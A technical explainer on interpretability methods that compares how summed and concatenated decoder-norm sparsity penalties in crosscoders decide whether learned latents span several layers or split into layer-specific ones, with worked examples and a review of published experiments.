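# How sparsity penalties decide whether learned components span layers or split apart

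## What are learned components, and what does it mean for one to span layers?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its weights, which training fixes, and its activations, the numbers those weights produce on a particular input. Neither comes in parts that a person can easily understand. A large language model has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore run a second round of training that breaks the network into simpler parts, called learned components. Some methods break up the activations, and others break up the weights.

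Both families depend on a sparsity penalty. Training adjusts a model to minimize a number called the loss, and a sparsity penalty is a term in the loss that grows as more components take part in explaining an input. It is meant to keep explanations short. In a method that covers several layers at once, the penalty also determines how much a component with parts in several layers adds to the loss. Depending on that amount, the method may describe the same network with one component covering five layers or with five components covering one layer each.

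### The residual stream

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

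$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, which some neurons and attention heads seem to do. So a piece of information that enters the stream at layer 3 may well still be there at layer 12.

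The stream also has no preferred axes. If you rotate it and rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves identically. Individual coordinates of the vector therefore have no particular meaning, so a search for meaningful parts has to look for directions. Space in the stream is limited too. According to Elhage and colleagues, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

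### Superposition

In this report, a feature is something the network itself represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Many papers also use "feature" for the learned component that is supposed to match it, which this report calls a latent. The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector extends further along that direction when the feature is stronger.

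In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two, no longer at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so each overlaps its neighbours by about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and one active feature looks like weak activity in two others. A ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, can remove much of this interference when combined with a negative offset, and there is less to remove if features are rarely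 active at the same time.

Researchers disagree about whether large models use superposition as much as once assumed. The classic evidence is neurons with several unrelated meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But such neurons can arise without superposition, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. In an essay quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the mixed neurons in early models had other, mostly fixable causes. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.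 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as learned components.

These results weaken the case for learned components inside an MLP, where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons may be meaningful. They weaken the case less for the residual stream, which has no comparable units to interpret instead.

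### Sparse autoencoders and why they need a penalty

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$) that detects it, an activation $f_i(x)$ that is zero or positive, and a decoder vector $d_i$ that it contributes to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to an MLP with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and between 512 and 131,072 latents.

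When there are more latents than dimensions, reconstruction alone does not determine which latents should be active. In a plane with three available directions, east, north and north-east, the point one step east and one step north is the sum of one unit of east and one of north. It is also about 1.41 units of north-east, or any of infinitely many mixtures of the three, all of which reconstruct the point perfectly. Sparse methods favor few active latents, so here they select north-east alone. They would do so even if the network had computed "east" and "north" separately and both were present, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

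There are several ways to measure how much is active, and three of them come up constantly. For the list (3, 0, 4):

- L0 counts the entries that are not zero, which gives 2.
- L1 adds up their sizes: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the ordinary length of the vector: the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5.

L0 is closest to what researchers want, the number of latents in use. Its trouble is that a small change in an activation almost never changes the count, so gradient descent, which works by following small changes, gets no signal from it. The original sparse autoencoders therefore use L1, and their loss is

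$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. As written, this loss has a loophole. Halve every activation, double the length of every decoder vector, and the reconstruction is the same while the penalty has dropped by half. Barez and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to hold every decoder vector at length one. The alternative is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so that rescaling gains nothing.

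### Crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder covers one place in the network. If a feature persists through five layers, five separately trained autoencoders will each find their own version of it, with nothing to link the five. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that its writers call preliminary, proposed a single dictionary for all the layers together. For an input $x$ with activations $a^l(x)$ at layer $l$, the crosscoder first computes

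$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{l} W^l_{enc}\, a^l(x) + b_{enc}\right)$$

and then reconstructs each layer from the same $f(x)$:

$$\hat{a}^l(x) = W^l_{dec}\, f(x) + b^l_{dec}$$

A latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each layer, but only one activation. That activation is computed from a sum over all the layers, and it scales each of the latent's decoder vectors. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over layers, $\sum_l \|a^l(x) - \hat{a}^l(x)\|^2$, plus a sparsity penalty.

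A latent's decoder norm at a given layer is the length of its decoder vector there. Suppose a latent has decoder norms of 3, 0 and 4 in three layers and an activation of 2. It adds a vector of length 6 to the first layer's reconstruction, nothing to the second and a vector of length 8 to the third. A penalty that multiplies activations by decoder norms can use the sum of the three norms (7) or the length of the three decoder vectors concatenated into one vector (5). This choice strongly affects which latents survive training.

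The decoder vectors can point in different directions at different layers. Earlier work had looked for features by searching for the same direction in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues instead count a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs. In their trained crosscoder, the directions changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the decoder norms stayed large. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent takes its input from the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it too has a decoder vector for each of several layers.

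### Parameter decomposition

The second family of methods decomposes the network's weights. It treats all the weights as one long vector and tries to write that vector as a sum of simpler ones, called components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input, and each should be simple. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over several layers, but together they form one vector, and ablating that vector (setting it to zero) should not change the output on inputs unrelated to the sky. Such a component can in principle span the whole network.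 To save memory, current versions learn smaller pieces and group them afterwards. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix and are zero in all the others, so a component spans layers only if the grouping step combines pieces from different layers.

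### Two meanings of "spans layers"

A crosscoder component is a latent, and it spans layers if it has sizeable decoder vectors in several of them. In parameter decomposition, a component is a piece of the weights, and it spans layers if it is non-zero in several of them. The crosscoder definition concerns activations, which Braun and colleagues describe as the result of a network's mechanisms, while the parameter decomposition definition concerns the mechanisms themselves.

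A feature can appear in many layers even if only one layer computes it. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 computes a feature and no later layer changes it. It follows from the definitions that a crosscoder latent for this feature can have large decoder vectors in every layer from 3 onwards, even though the weights that compute it are all in layer 3.

Even within crosscoders, "span" can mean two things, because a latent has an input side and an output side. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight places in the middle layers of four language models and scored each latent from 1 (everything in one layer) to 8 (spread evenly). The average score was above 7 when they measured decoder norms. It was about 2 when they set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They regard this as a failure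 of the standard crosscoder, and report that latents that depend on a single layer tend to detect surface patterns such as digits. Some of these latents may be less of a problem, because a feature that persists in the residual stream is available at every layer, so a crosscoder can detect it at one layer and still reconstruct it correctly at the rest. On either reading, a latent can have large decoder norms in eight layers without all eight affecting whether it is active.

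### Why a component might really span layers

A feature can span layers because it persists, as in the layer-3 example, or because the network may spread a single computation over several layers, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Because the stream is additive, layer 8 receives everything layer 7 received, plus layer 7's output. If a computation doesn't use that extra output, the two layers work side by side on the same input, as "almost parallel branches", and each can supply part of the answer. A model has room to do this when it has more layers than the computation has steps. Braun and colleagues built a toy network that does this, computing 100 simple functions with 50 neurons split equally between two layers. A divided computation like this spans layers in the weights as well as in the crosscoder's sense, while a persistent feature spans them only in the crosscoder's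 sense.

A hypothetical example from the Anthropic note illustrates both reasons. Features 1 and 2 are present in the residual stream by some layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which might represent "1 and 2 are both present", and all three features remain at layer L+4. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each layer would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 latents. Most arrows in a causal diagram of these latents would connect a feature to its own copy one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, and its diagram would show only features 1 and 2 producing feature 3.

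Trained crosscoders are harder to interpret than the ideal one. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' decoder norms peaked in one layer and fell off on either side, sometimes abruptly but often so gradually that the norm was substantial in most layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce a gradual rise, but so would one layer producing the feature and the next amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question to future circuit analysis.

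A component may also span layers because of the loss, a third possible cause that is unrelated to how the network works. If 13 latents become three because the network has three features, the merger removes duplicates and the simpler diagram is better. If the penalty favours sharing, one component may combine two mechanisms that merely tend to be active together, and ablating it will disable both. If the penalty discourages sharing, one mechanism may be split into several layer-specific pieces. Someone who removes one piece and believes the behaviour is gone will have left the others in place.

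## Does adding up decoder norms favour shared or layer-specific components?

Adding up decoder norms favours neither shared nor layer-specific components, as long as a component's parts in different layers are always active together. One shared component then receives the same penalty as an equivalent set of layer-specific ones. If the parts are sometimes active separately, or if one part is much weaker than another, the sum favours layer-specific components. The main alternative, which takes the norm of a component's decoder vectors joined into one, penalises a shared component less than the equivalent set. The outcome also depends on how many latents the crosscoder has and how researchers scale each layer's activations before training.

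Let $d_i^l$ be the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $l$, and $f_i(x)$ its activation on input $x$. The summed-norm and concatenated-norm penalties are

$$P_{\text{sum}} = \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \|d_i^l\|, \qquad P_{\text{cat}} = \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sqrt{\sum_l \|d_i^l\|^2}$$

The sum of the decoder norms equals the concatenated norm for a latent with a decoder vector in only one layer. For any other latent the sum is larger, and the gap is widest when all the decoder norms are equal. A latent with a decoder norm of 1 in each of 18 layers has a penalty of 18 per unit of activation under the sum and about 4.2 (the square root of 18) under the concatenated norm. These figures and the worked examples that follow are calculations from the two formulas, not published results.

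### Why Anthropic chose the sum

A crosscoder is mathematically a single sparse autoencoder whose input is the activations of all the layers stacked into one long vector. The usual penalty for that autoencoder would use the norm of each decoder vector concatenated across layers. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they used the sum of the per-layer norms in all their experiments.

One is that the sum makes losses comparable. With it, the crosscoder's whole loss separates by layer:

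$$\sum_l \left( \|a^l(x) - \hat{a}^l(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i^l\| \right)$$

Each bracket has the same form as the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder at that layer, so researchers can compare a crosscoder's loss with the total loss of separately trained autoencoders. Lindsey and colleagues did this for an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, although at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. Under the concatenated norm, a crosscoder could lower its loss just by spreading latents over layers, so a lower loss would be weak evidence that it had found real structure.

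Their other reason is that the sum brings out layer-specific latents. The evidence came from model diffing, in which researchers train a crosscoder on activations from two models instead of two layers, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. The formulas are the same, and much of the published argument about these penalties comes from that setting. In model diffing, the sum produced a mixture of shared and model-specific latents, while the concatenated norm tended to produce only shared ones.

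Lindsey and colleagues also concede that the concatenated norm achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and global L0, which counts each active latent once however many layers it covers. They suggest using it when neither layer-specific latents nor comparisons with autoencoders matter. Its advantage makes sense because the summed norm, as they describe it, approximates the number of (feature, layer) pairs in use. In their three-feature example, the autoencoders' 13 latents and the ideal crosscoder's three both use 13 pairs. If every feature has a strength of 1 wherever it is present, merging the autoencoders' duplicate latents leaves the summed penalty at 13 but cuts the concatenated penalty from 13 to about 6.2.

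### Parts that always occur together

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activations of four layers, always to all four at once. Call that length the concept's strength in a layer. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and four decoder vectors of length 1 reconstructs the concept perfectly. So do four layer-specific latents, and so does any arrangement in between. Leaving out the factor $\lambda$, the costs are:

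| Layers covered by each latent | Latents | Summed norm | Concatenated norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.41 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Summing the decoder norms gives every arrangement the same penalty. With the concatenated norm, the fully shared latent has half the penalty of the fully split set. The penalties under the sum are equal even if the parts differ in strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that, under the sum, one latent with decoder vectors in two models has the same penalty as two latents with one decoder vector each, whatever the vectors' lengths.

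The same argument applies to a whole crosscoder. Each latent can be split into one piece per layer, with every piece keeping the original encoder. The activations stay the same, so the reconstruction and the summed penalty do too. The new dictionary may have 18 times as many latents and contains no shared components, yet its loss is identical. With an unlimited number of latents, the summed-norm loss therefore never favours sharing. Under the concatenated norm, the same split increases the penalty on every latent that spans more than one layer.

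### Parts that sometimes occur apart

Features in a real network are unlikely to be this regular. A concept might be present in layer 5 whenever it comes up, but in layer 6 only in some contexts. Suppose it has a strength of 1 in layer 5 on every occurrence, and a strength of 1 in layer 6 on a fraction $q$ of them. There are at least three ways to describe this, with the following average costs per occurrence:

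| Description | Summed norm | Concatenated norm | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, always active | 2 | 1.41 | $1-q$ |
| One latent for layer 5, one for layer 6 | $1+q$ | $1+q$ | 0 |
| One shared latent for joint occurrences, one layer-5 latent for the rest | $1+q$ | $1+0.41q$ | 0 |

The always-active shared latent incurs the same penalty on every occurrence, including those where it isn't needed at layer 6. Under the sum, the two layer-specific latents have a lower total penalty for any $q$ below 1. Under the concatenated norm, the shared latent has the lower penalty once $q$ exceeds about 0.41. Based on the penalties alone, a concept whose two parts coincide only half the time would therefore be split under the sum and shared under the concatenated norm.

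Reconstruction error favours splitting under both penalties. When the concept is absent from layer 6, the shared latent still adds a vector of length 1 there, which produces a squared error of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, including this error raises the break-even point for the concatenated norm from 0.41 to about 0.80. Training can reduce the average error by shortening the layer-6 decoder vector to length $q$, the length that minimises it, and the break-even point is then about 0.65. Under the sum, the shortened latent has the same penalty as splitting, $1+q$, so its remaining reconstruction error makes splitting the better option.

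The combination in the table's last row avoids the error without giving up sharing. A crosscoder can implement it because each encoder receives input from both layers. With a positive weight on layer 5 and an equal negative weight on layer 6, a latent is active only when the concept is in layer 5 alone. Under the concatenated norm, this combination has the lowest penalty for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Under the sum, it has the same penalty as two layer-specific latents. The summed penalty is therefore no lower for a dictionary that records that the two parts often occur together than for one that omits this. Minder and colleagues describe a similar tie for a concept that is sometimes present in both models and sometimes in only one, and identify it as one way a latent can wrongly appear exclusive to a model.

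### Weak parts

Now suppose the two parts always occur together but differ in strength: 1 in one layer and 0.2 in the other. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and assume that its decoder vectors already point in the right directions, so that training only has to find their lengths, $u$ and $v$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two losses are

$$(1-u)^2 + (0.2-v)^2 + 0.5\,(u+v)$$

$$(1-u)^2 + (0.2-v)^2 + 0.5\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$$

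The summed version is smallest at $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0$, and the concatenated version at about $u = 0.755$ and $v = 0.151$. Both penalties shorten the decoder vectors, an effect known as shrinkage. The summed penalty subtracts 0.25 from each length and stops at zero, which eliminates the weak part. The concatenated penalty multiplies both lengths by the same factor, so the weak part remains a fifth as long as the strong one. Anyone inspecting the decoder norms would call the first latent layer-specific and the second shared, although the concept is the same.

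The reason lies in how each penalty changes when $v$ is close to zero. Starting from $v = 0$, lengthening the weak decoder vector slightly reduces the squared error at a rate of 0.4 per unit of length. Under the sum, it increases the penalty at a rate of 0.5, however short the vector is, so the vector stays at zero. Under the concatenated norm, the penalty increases at a rate of

$$0.5 \times \frac{v}{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}$$

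which is zero when $v = 0$, provided that $u$ is not. Once a latent has a decoder vector in one layer, the first small piece of another is almost free. Minder and colleagues plot the gradients of the two penalties and find that the sum drives one of the two decoder norms towards zero much more quickly.

The contrast grows with more layers. If a concept has a strength of 0.1 in each of 18 layers, the sum removes it entirely, because every part is below the cut-off of 0.25, whether the parts belong to one latent or 18. Under the concatenated norm, a shared latent has a combined strength of about 0.42, which is above the cut-off, so it remains with a decoder norm of about 0.04 in each layer. Activations in a real crosscoder vary from input to input, which moves the cut-off, but a concept that is weak in each of many layers will still be harder to find with the sum.

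Statisticians worked out this behaviour years before crosscoders existed. In the lasso, a form of regression, a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The group lasso sorts the coefficients into groups and penalises the length of each group's vector, so that whole groups drop out together. The shrinkage rules, as *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (2015) gives them, are

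$$y_i\left(1-\frac{\mu}{|y_i|}\right)_+ \quad \text{for single values}, \qquad y\left(1-\frac{\mu}{\|y\|}\right)_+ \quad \text{for a group}$$

where the plus sign means that a negative bracket becomes zero. Setting $\mu = 0.25$ reproduces the results above.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, point out that the group lasso produces no sparsity within a group, so if one member is non-zero, they all are. *Sparsity with sign-coherent groups of variables via the cooperative-Lasso* (2011) is slightly more cautious, calling it "improbable" that one member is exactly zero when another is not.

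Both crosscoder penalties are in effect group lassos, but they group decoder weights differently. The sum treats a latent's decoder vector in each layer as a separate group, so training can remove a latent from a single layer. The concatenated norm puts all of a latent's decoder vectors in one group, so the penalty removes the latent from every layer or from none. A latent trained with the concatenated norm will therefore usually have at least a small decoder norm in every layer, and the number of layers it "spans" will depend on which norms a researcher counts as small.

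Friedman and colleagues propose a compromise, the sparse group lasso, which adds the two kinds of penalty together. In the example, a weight of 0.25 on each norm gives lengths of about 0.75 and 0.064. The weak part survives, but a part with a strength below 0.125 would not. Such a penalty would penalise a shared component less than separate ones and still set weak parts to exactly zero.

### How many latents the crosscoder has

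Summing decoder norms doesn't favour merging latents when the dictionary is unlimited, but real dictionaries are limited. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain the effect of this limit for two models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic. A shared latent has twice the penalty of a latent in one model, but it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large if the concept is worth representing at all. When latents are scarce, training therefore lowers the loss more by using them for shared features.

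With $\lambda = 0.5$, representing a part of strength 1 in one layer lowers the loss by about 0.56 after the penalty. A latent shared by two layers lowers it by 1.13, and one shared by 18 layers lowers it by about 10. A layer-specific latent of the same strength would have to be active 18 times as often to match the total reduction from the 18-layer latent. The pressure to share should therefore be considerably stronger in a crosscoder that covers a whole network than in the two-model crosscoders where researchers have mostly studied it.

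A shortage of latents can also produce sharing that training would otherwise avoid. The earlier concept is always present in layer 5 and is present in layer 6 on a fraction $q$ of its occurrences. If only one latent is available for it, the best layer-6 decoder vector under the sum with $\lambda = 0.5$ has length $q - 0.25$. The latent is therefore shared whenever the concept appears in layer 6 on more than a quarter of its occurrences, even though splitting the two parts between two latents would lower the training loss if a second were available.

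Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their explanation on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents were active more often, which suggests that each had to cover more material to be included in the dictionary. This is indirect evidence that features compete for latents, since they measured how often latents were active, not how often training wrongly merged features. The second dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so competition apparently begins before latents run out. They believe that crosscoders for real models are well within the range where features compete, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

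Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that in synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, crosscoders consistently learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. They attribute this to the joint reconstruction error, which a shared latent reduces in both models at once. But their crosscoders limit the number of active latents instead of penalising decoder norms, and such a limit also favours sharing, so the result does not establish how much of the effect would remain under the summed-norm penalty.

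### How researchers scale the layers

Decoder norms depend on the scale of each layer's activations, so a concept can look layer-specific only because one layer's activations are shorter. Suppose one layer's activations are a fifth as long as another's, and a concept makes up the same proportion of both. Its strengths might then be 1 and 0.2, as in the shrinkage example, and the summed penalty would remove it from the layer with shorter activations. If researchers first rescale the two layers to the same typical length, the strengths become 1 and 1, and the penalty keeps both parts at 0.75.

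The imbalance arises because the error is squared and the penalty is not. Shrinking a layer's activations by a factor of five divides the potential reduction in error by 25 but the penalty by only five, so the cut-off for removing a part becomes five times higher relative to the size of the layer's activations. Dividing each layer's squared error by its variance but leaving the decoder norms in the original units would overcompensate. The relative cut-off in the quiet layer would become five times lower than it should be, and the louder layer would lose its weak parts instead.

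Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer's activations before training so that all layers contribute comparably to the loss. *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) describes a similar step for the group lasso, standardising predictors at the group level and weighting the penalty to adjust for group size. In model diffing, scale may differ between models. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model they studied had larger activation norms than its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of relative decoder norms towards the chat model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which covers four models at once, sets out a version of the summed-norm penalty but limits the number of active latents in its experiments instead, partly because that number is more stable when activation scales differ.

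Normalising layers can make a feature in the residual stream appear to fade when its size hasn't changed. A feature that layer 3 adds and no later layer changes has a vector of the same length from layer 3 onwards. If the stream is five times as long by layer 12, normalisation scales the feature's strength to 1 at layer 3 but 0.2 at layer 12. The penalty on summed decoder norms then removes it from layer 12, although it is still present there in full. Without normalisation, it would have survived equally at both layers. Both scalings are valid, since the normalised one measures a feature's share of a layer and the unnormalised one measures its absolute size, but the choice affects which features appear to persist. Some of the gradual decay that Lindsey and colleagues saw in decoder norms at later layers could come from normalisation.

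### Why the sum has a reputation for both

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that summing the two models' decoder norms "encourages feature exclusivity", unlike computing one norm over both models. Later in the note, they argue that training with this summed penalty favours shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise say that standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features. These statements are compatible because each is relative to a different baseline.

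Compared with the concatenated norm, the sum of decoder norms favours exclusive latents, because it doesn't reduce the penalty for sharing a latent across layers and it sets weak decoder vectors exactly to zero. In experiments on Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that crosscoders with a joint penalty produced no latents exclusive to one input.

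The claim about sharing compares two uses of a scarce latent under the same penalty. A latent that serves two layers reduces more error than one that serves a single layer, and under the sum its penalty grows only in proportion. This advantage comes from the limit on the number of latents, so it should weaken as the dictionary grows. The concatenated norm penalises a shared latent less than separate layer-specific ones, whatever the dictionary size.

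Whether the concatenated norm gives shared latents a "discount" depends on the $\lambda$ used with each penalty. Researchers seldom compare the two penalties at the same $\lambda$. They usually tune it until a chosen number of latents is active, as Minder and colleagues did in aiming for an L0 of 100. Suppose this tuning doubles $\lambda$ for the concatenated norm. The shared latent in the four-layer example then has a penalty of 4 under either norm, while a single-layer latent has a penalty of 1 under the sum and 2 under the concatenated norm. The concatenated norm now looks like a surcharge on layer-specific components. The ratio between the shared and single-layer penalties is the same at any $\lambda$. A latent with equal decoder norms in four layers is penalised four times as much as a latent with that norm in one layer under the sum, and twice as much under the concatenated norm.

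## What do trained crosscoders show when the norm is changed?

In a direct comparison on two layers of one model, the summed-norm penalty made between 1% and 28% of latents layer-specific, depending on the penalty's strength, while the concatenated-norm penalty produced no layer-specific latents. The formulas predict the direction of this difference but not its size.

The comparison is in an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, using about three million tokens. For each latent they computed the ratio

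$$r = \frac{\|d^{16}\|}{\|d^{12}\| + \|d^{16}\|}$$

and counted the latent as specific to layer 12 if $r$ was below 0.1 and to layer 16 if it was above 0.9. Either way, one decoder vector has to be more than nine times as long as the other.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | L0, summed | L0, concatenated | Layer 12 only, summed | Layer 16 only, summed | Either layer only, concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
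| 0.001 | 2,707.5 | 3,044.8 | 7.27% | 20.75% | 0% |
| 0.003 | 619.5 | 1,003.9 | 0.06% | 7.11% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 62.9 | 104.1 | 0.02% | 1.07% | 0% |

Crosscoders that fix the number of active latents and have no norm penalty also produced no layer-specific latents.

The 28% comes from a crosscoder that is too dense to be useful for interpretation. About 2,700 of its latents are active on an average token, more than the 2,048 dimensions of either layer. At $\lambda = 0.01$, L0 is 63, close to the 64 that Delisle and Tan use for most of their autoencoders. If the percentages refer to the whole dictionary, that crosscoder has about 88 latents specific to layer 16 and two specific to layer 12. So nearly all latents were still shared under the sum at a useful level of sparsity.

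### How much the comparison can bear

Delisle and Tan used the same $\lambda$ for both norms, so each pair of crosscoders also differs in L0. Much of that difference follows from the formulas, because a latent with equal decoder norms in two layers has a penalty 1.41 times as high under the sum. Interpolating between the published L0 values on a logarithmic scale suggests that the sum would need a $\lambda$ about 1.3 to 1.4 times smaller to match the L0 of the concatenated runs, which is roughly what we would expect if most latents are shared about equally between the layers.

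The mismatch in L0 can't explain why the concatenated norm gave no layer-specific latents. The concatenated-norm runs, at L0s of 104 and 1,004, fall between summed-norm runs at 63, 620 and 2,708, all three of which had some layer-specific latents. But the mismatch makes the size of the difference between the norms uncertain. The comparison also doesn't include reconstruction error for these runs, so it's unclear how much either norm reduces reconstruction accuracy.

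Each figure also comes from a single random seed. Delisle and Tan used three seeds to train crosscoders with a fixed number of active latents on the same two layers. About 73% of the latents in one run had a close match in another, but among the 50 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction, fewer than 3% had one. With that much variation, the difference between two latents and none means little, though the difference between 1,700 latents (the 20.75%) and none is far too large for the seed to explain.

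In a control, the crosscoder received two copies of layer 12, and neither norm produced a latent specific to one copy. This shows that training doesn't drop decoder vectors at random, but the control is easy to pass. For any given activations, the loss depends on both copies' decoder vectors in exactly the same way, so the vectors should be equally long under either norm. The exception would be latents that are always active together in fixed proportion. These could divide the copies between them without increasing the loss under the sum, but training evidently didn't produce such a split.

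They also doubled the component of the second copy's activations along their direction of greatest variance, which accounts for more than 90% of the variance at that layer. Again, neither norm produced exclusive latents. But doubling one direction should change the ratio of the two decoder norms by only about a factor of two, and their definition of an exclusive latent requires a factor of nine.

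### Why a stronger penalty left fewer layer-specific latents

The fall from 28% to 1% is the strangest result in the table. A stronger summed-norm penalty sets more weak decoder vectors to zero, so all else equal it should make more latents layer-specific, but fewer latents were layer-specific.

Perhaps most of the layer-specific latents at $\lambda = 0.001$ were small corrections. With 2,700 latents active at once, many must describe details left over after the main structure, and these details need not match between layers 12 and 16. A stronger penalty would remove these latents first. The remaining latents would also have to be broader, since only 63 are now active instead of 2,700, and a broad latent is more likely to contribute to both layers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' argument about competition for scarce latents suggests a similar effect, although it concerns dictionary size, which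 stayed fixed here.

The dominant direction in the activations may matter too. It is probably present in both layers, and as $\lambda$ rises, latents that describe anything smaller fall below the cut-off. Delisle and Tan have a method for training crosscoders with that direction removed. Repeating the comparison of norms with their method would show whether the layer-specific latents remain under a strong penalty when the dominant direction is gone.

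Layer-16 latents also outnumber layer-12 latents, by about three to one at the weakest penalty and by more than 50 to one at the strongest. There is good reason to expect this in the residual stream, because most of what layer 12 contains is still there at layer 16, while layers 13 to 16 add new features. But scale could produce the same pattern. Delisle and Tan applied the penalties to rescaled activations and then measured $r$ in the original units. If each layer had its own scale and layer 16's activations were typically twice as long, a latent with equal norms during training would have an $r$ of 0.67. To count as specific to layer 16, a latent would need a training norm only 4.5 times as large there as at layer 12. To count as specific to layer 12, it would need one 18 times as large there as at layer 16.

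A second pair of inputs strengthens the case for the scale explanation. In a comparison of layer 12 at training step 71,000 with layer 12 of the finished model, 13.43% of latents were specific to the earlier version and 0.64% to the final one at the weakest penalty. Additive layers can't explain that imbalance. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the figures were 0.10% and 0.02%.

The zeros under the concatenated norm probably don't mean that no feature is new between layers 12 and 16. A feature that layer 14 computes depends on what is already in layer 12, so when it is active, layer 12's activations shift on average in a predictable direction. A latent with a small second decoder vector can add that shift to the layer 12 reconstruction, which reduces the error slightly. Under the concatenated norm, this small vector adds almost nothing to the penalty, so training keeps it. A latent counted as "shared"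 may therefore represent a feature in one layer that only correlates with something in the other.

### How far latents spread across 18 layers

A crosscoder trained on only two layers can't show whether a latent spans three layers or 15. The earliest evidence on that comes from the 18-layer crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained in October 2024. They used only the summed norm, so there is no run with a different norm to compare it with.

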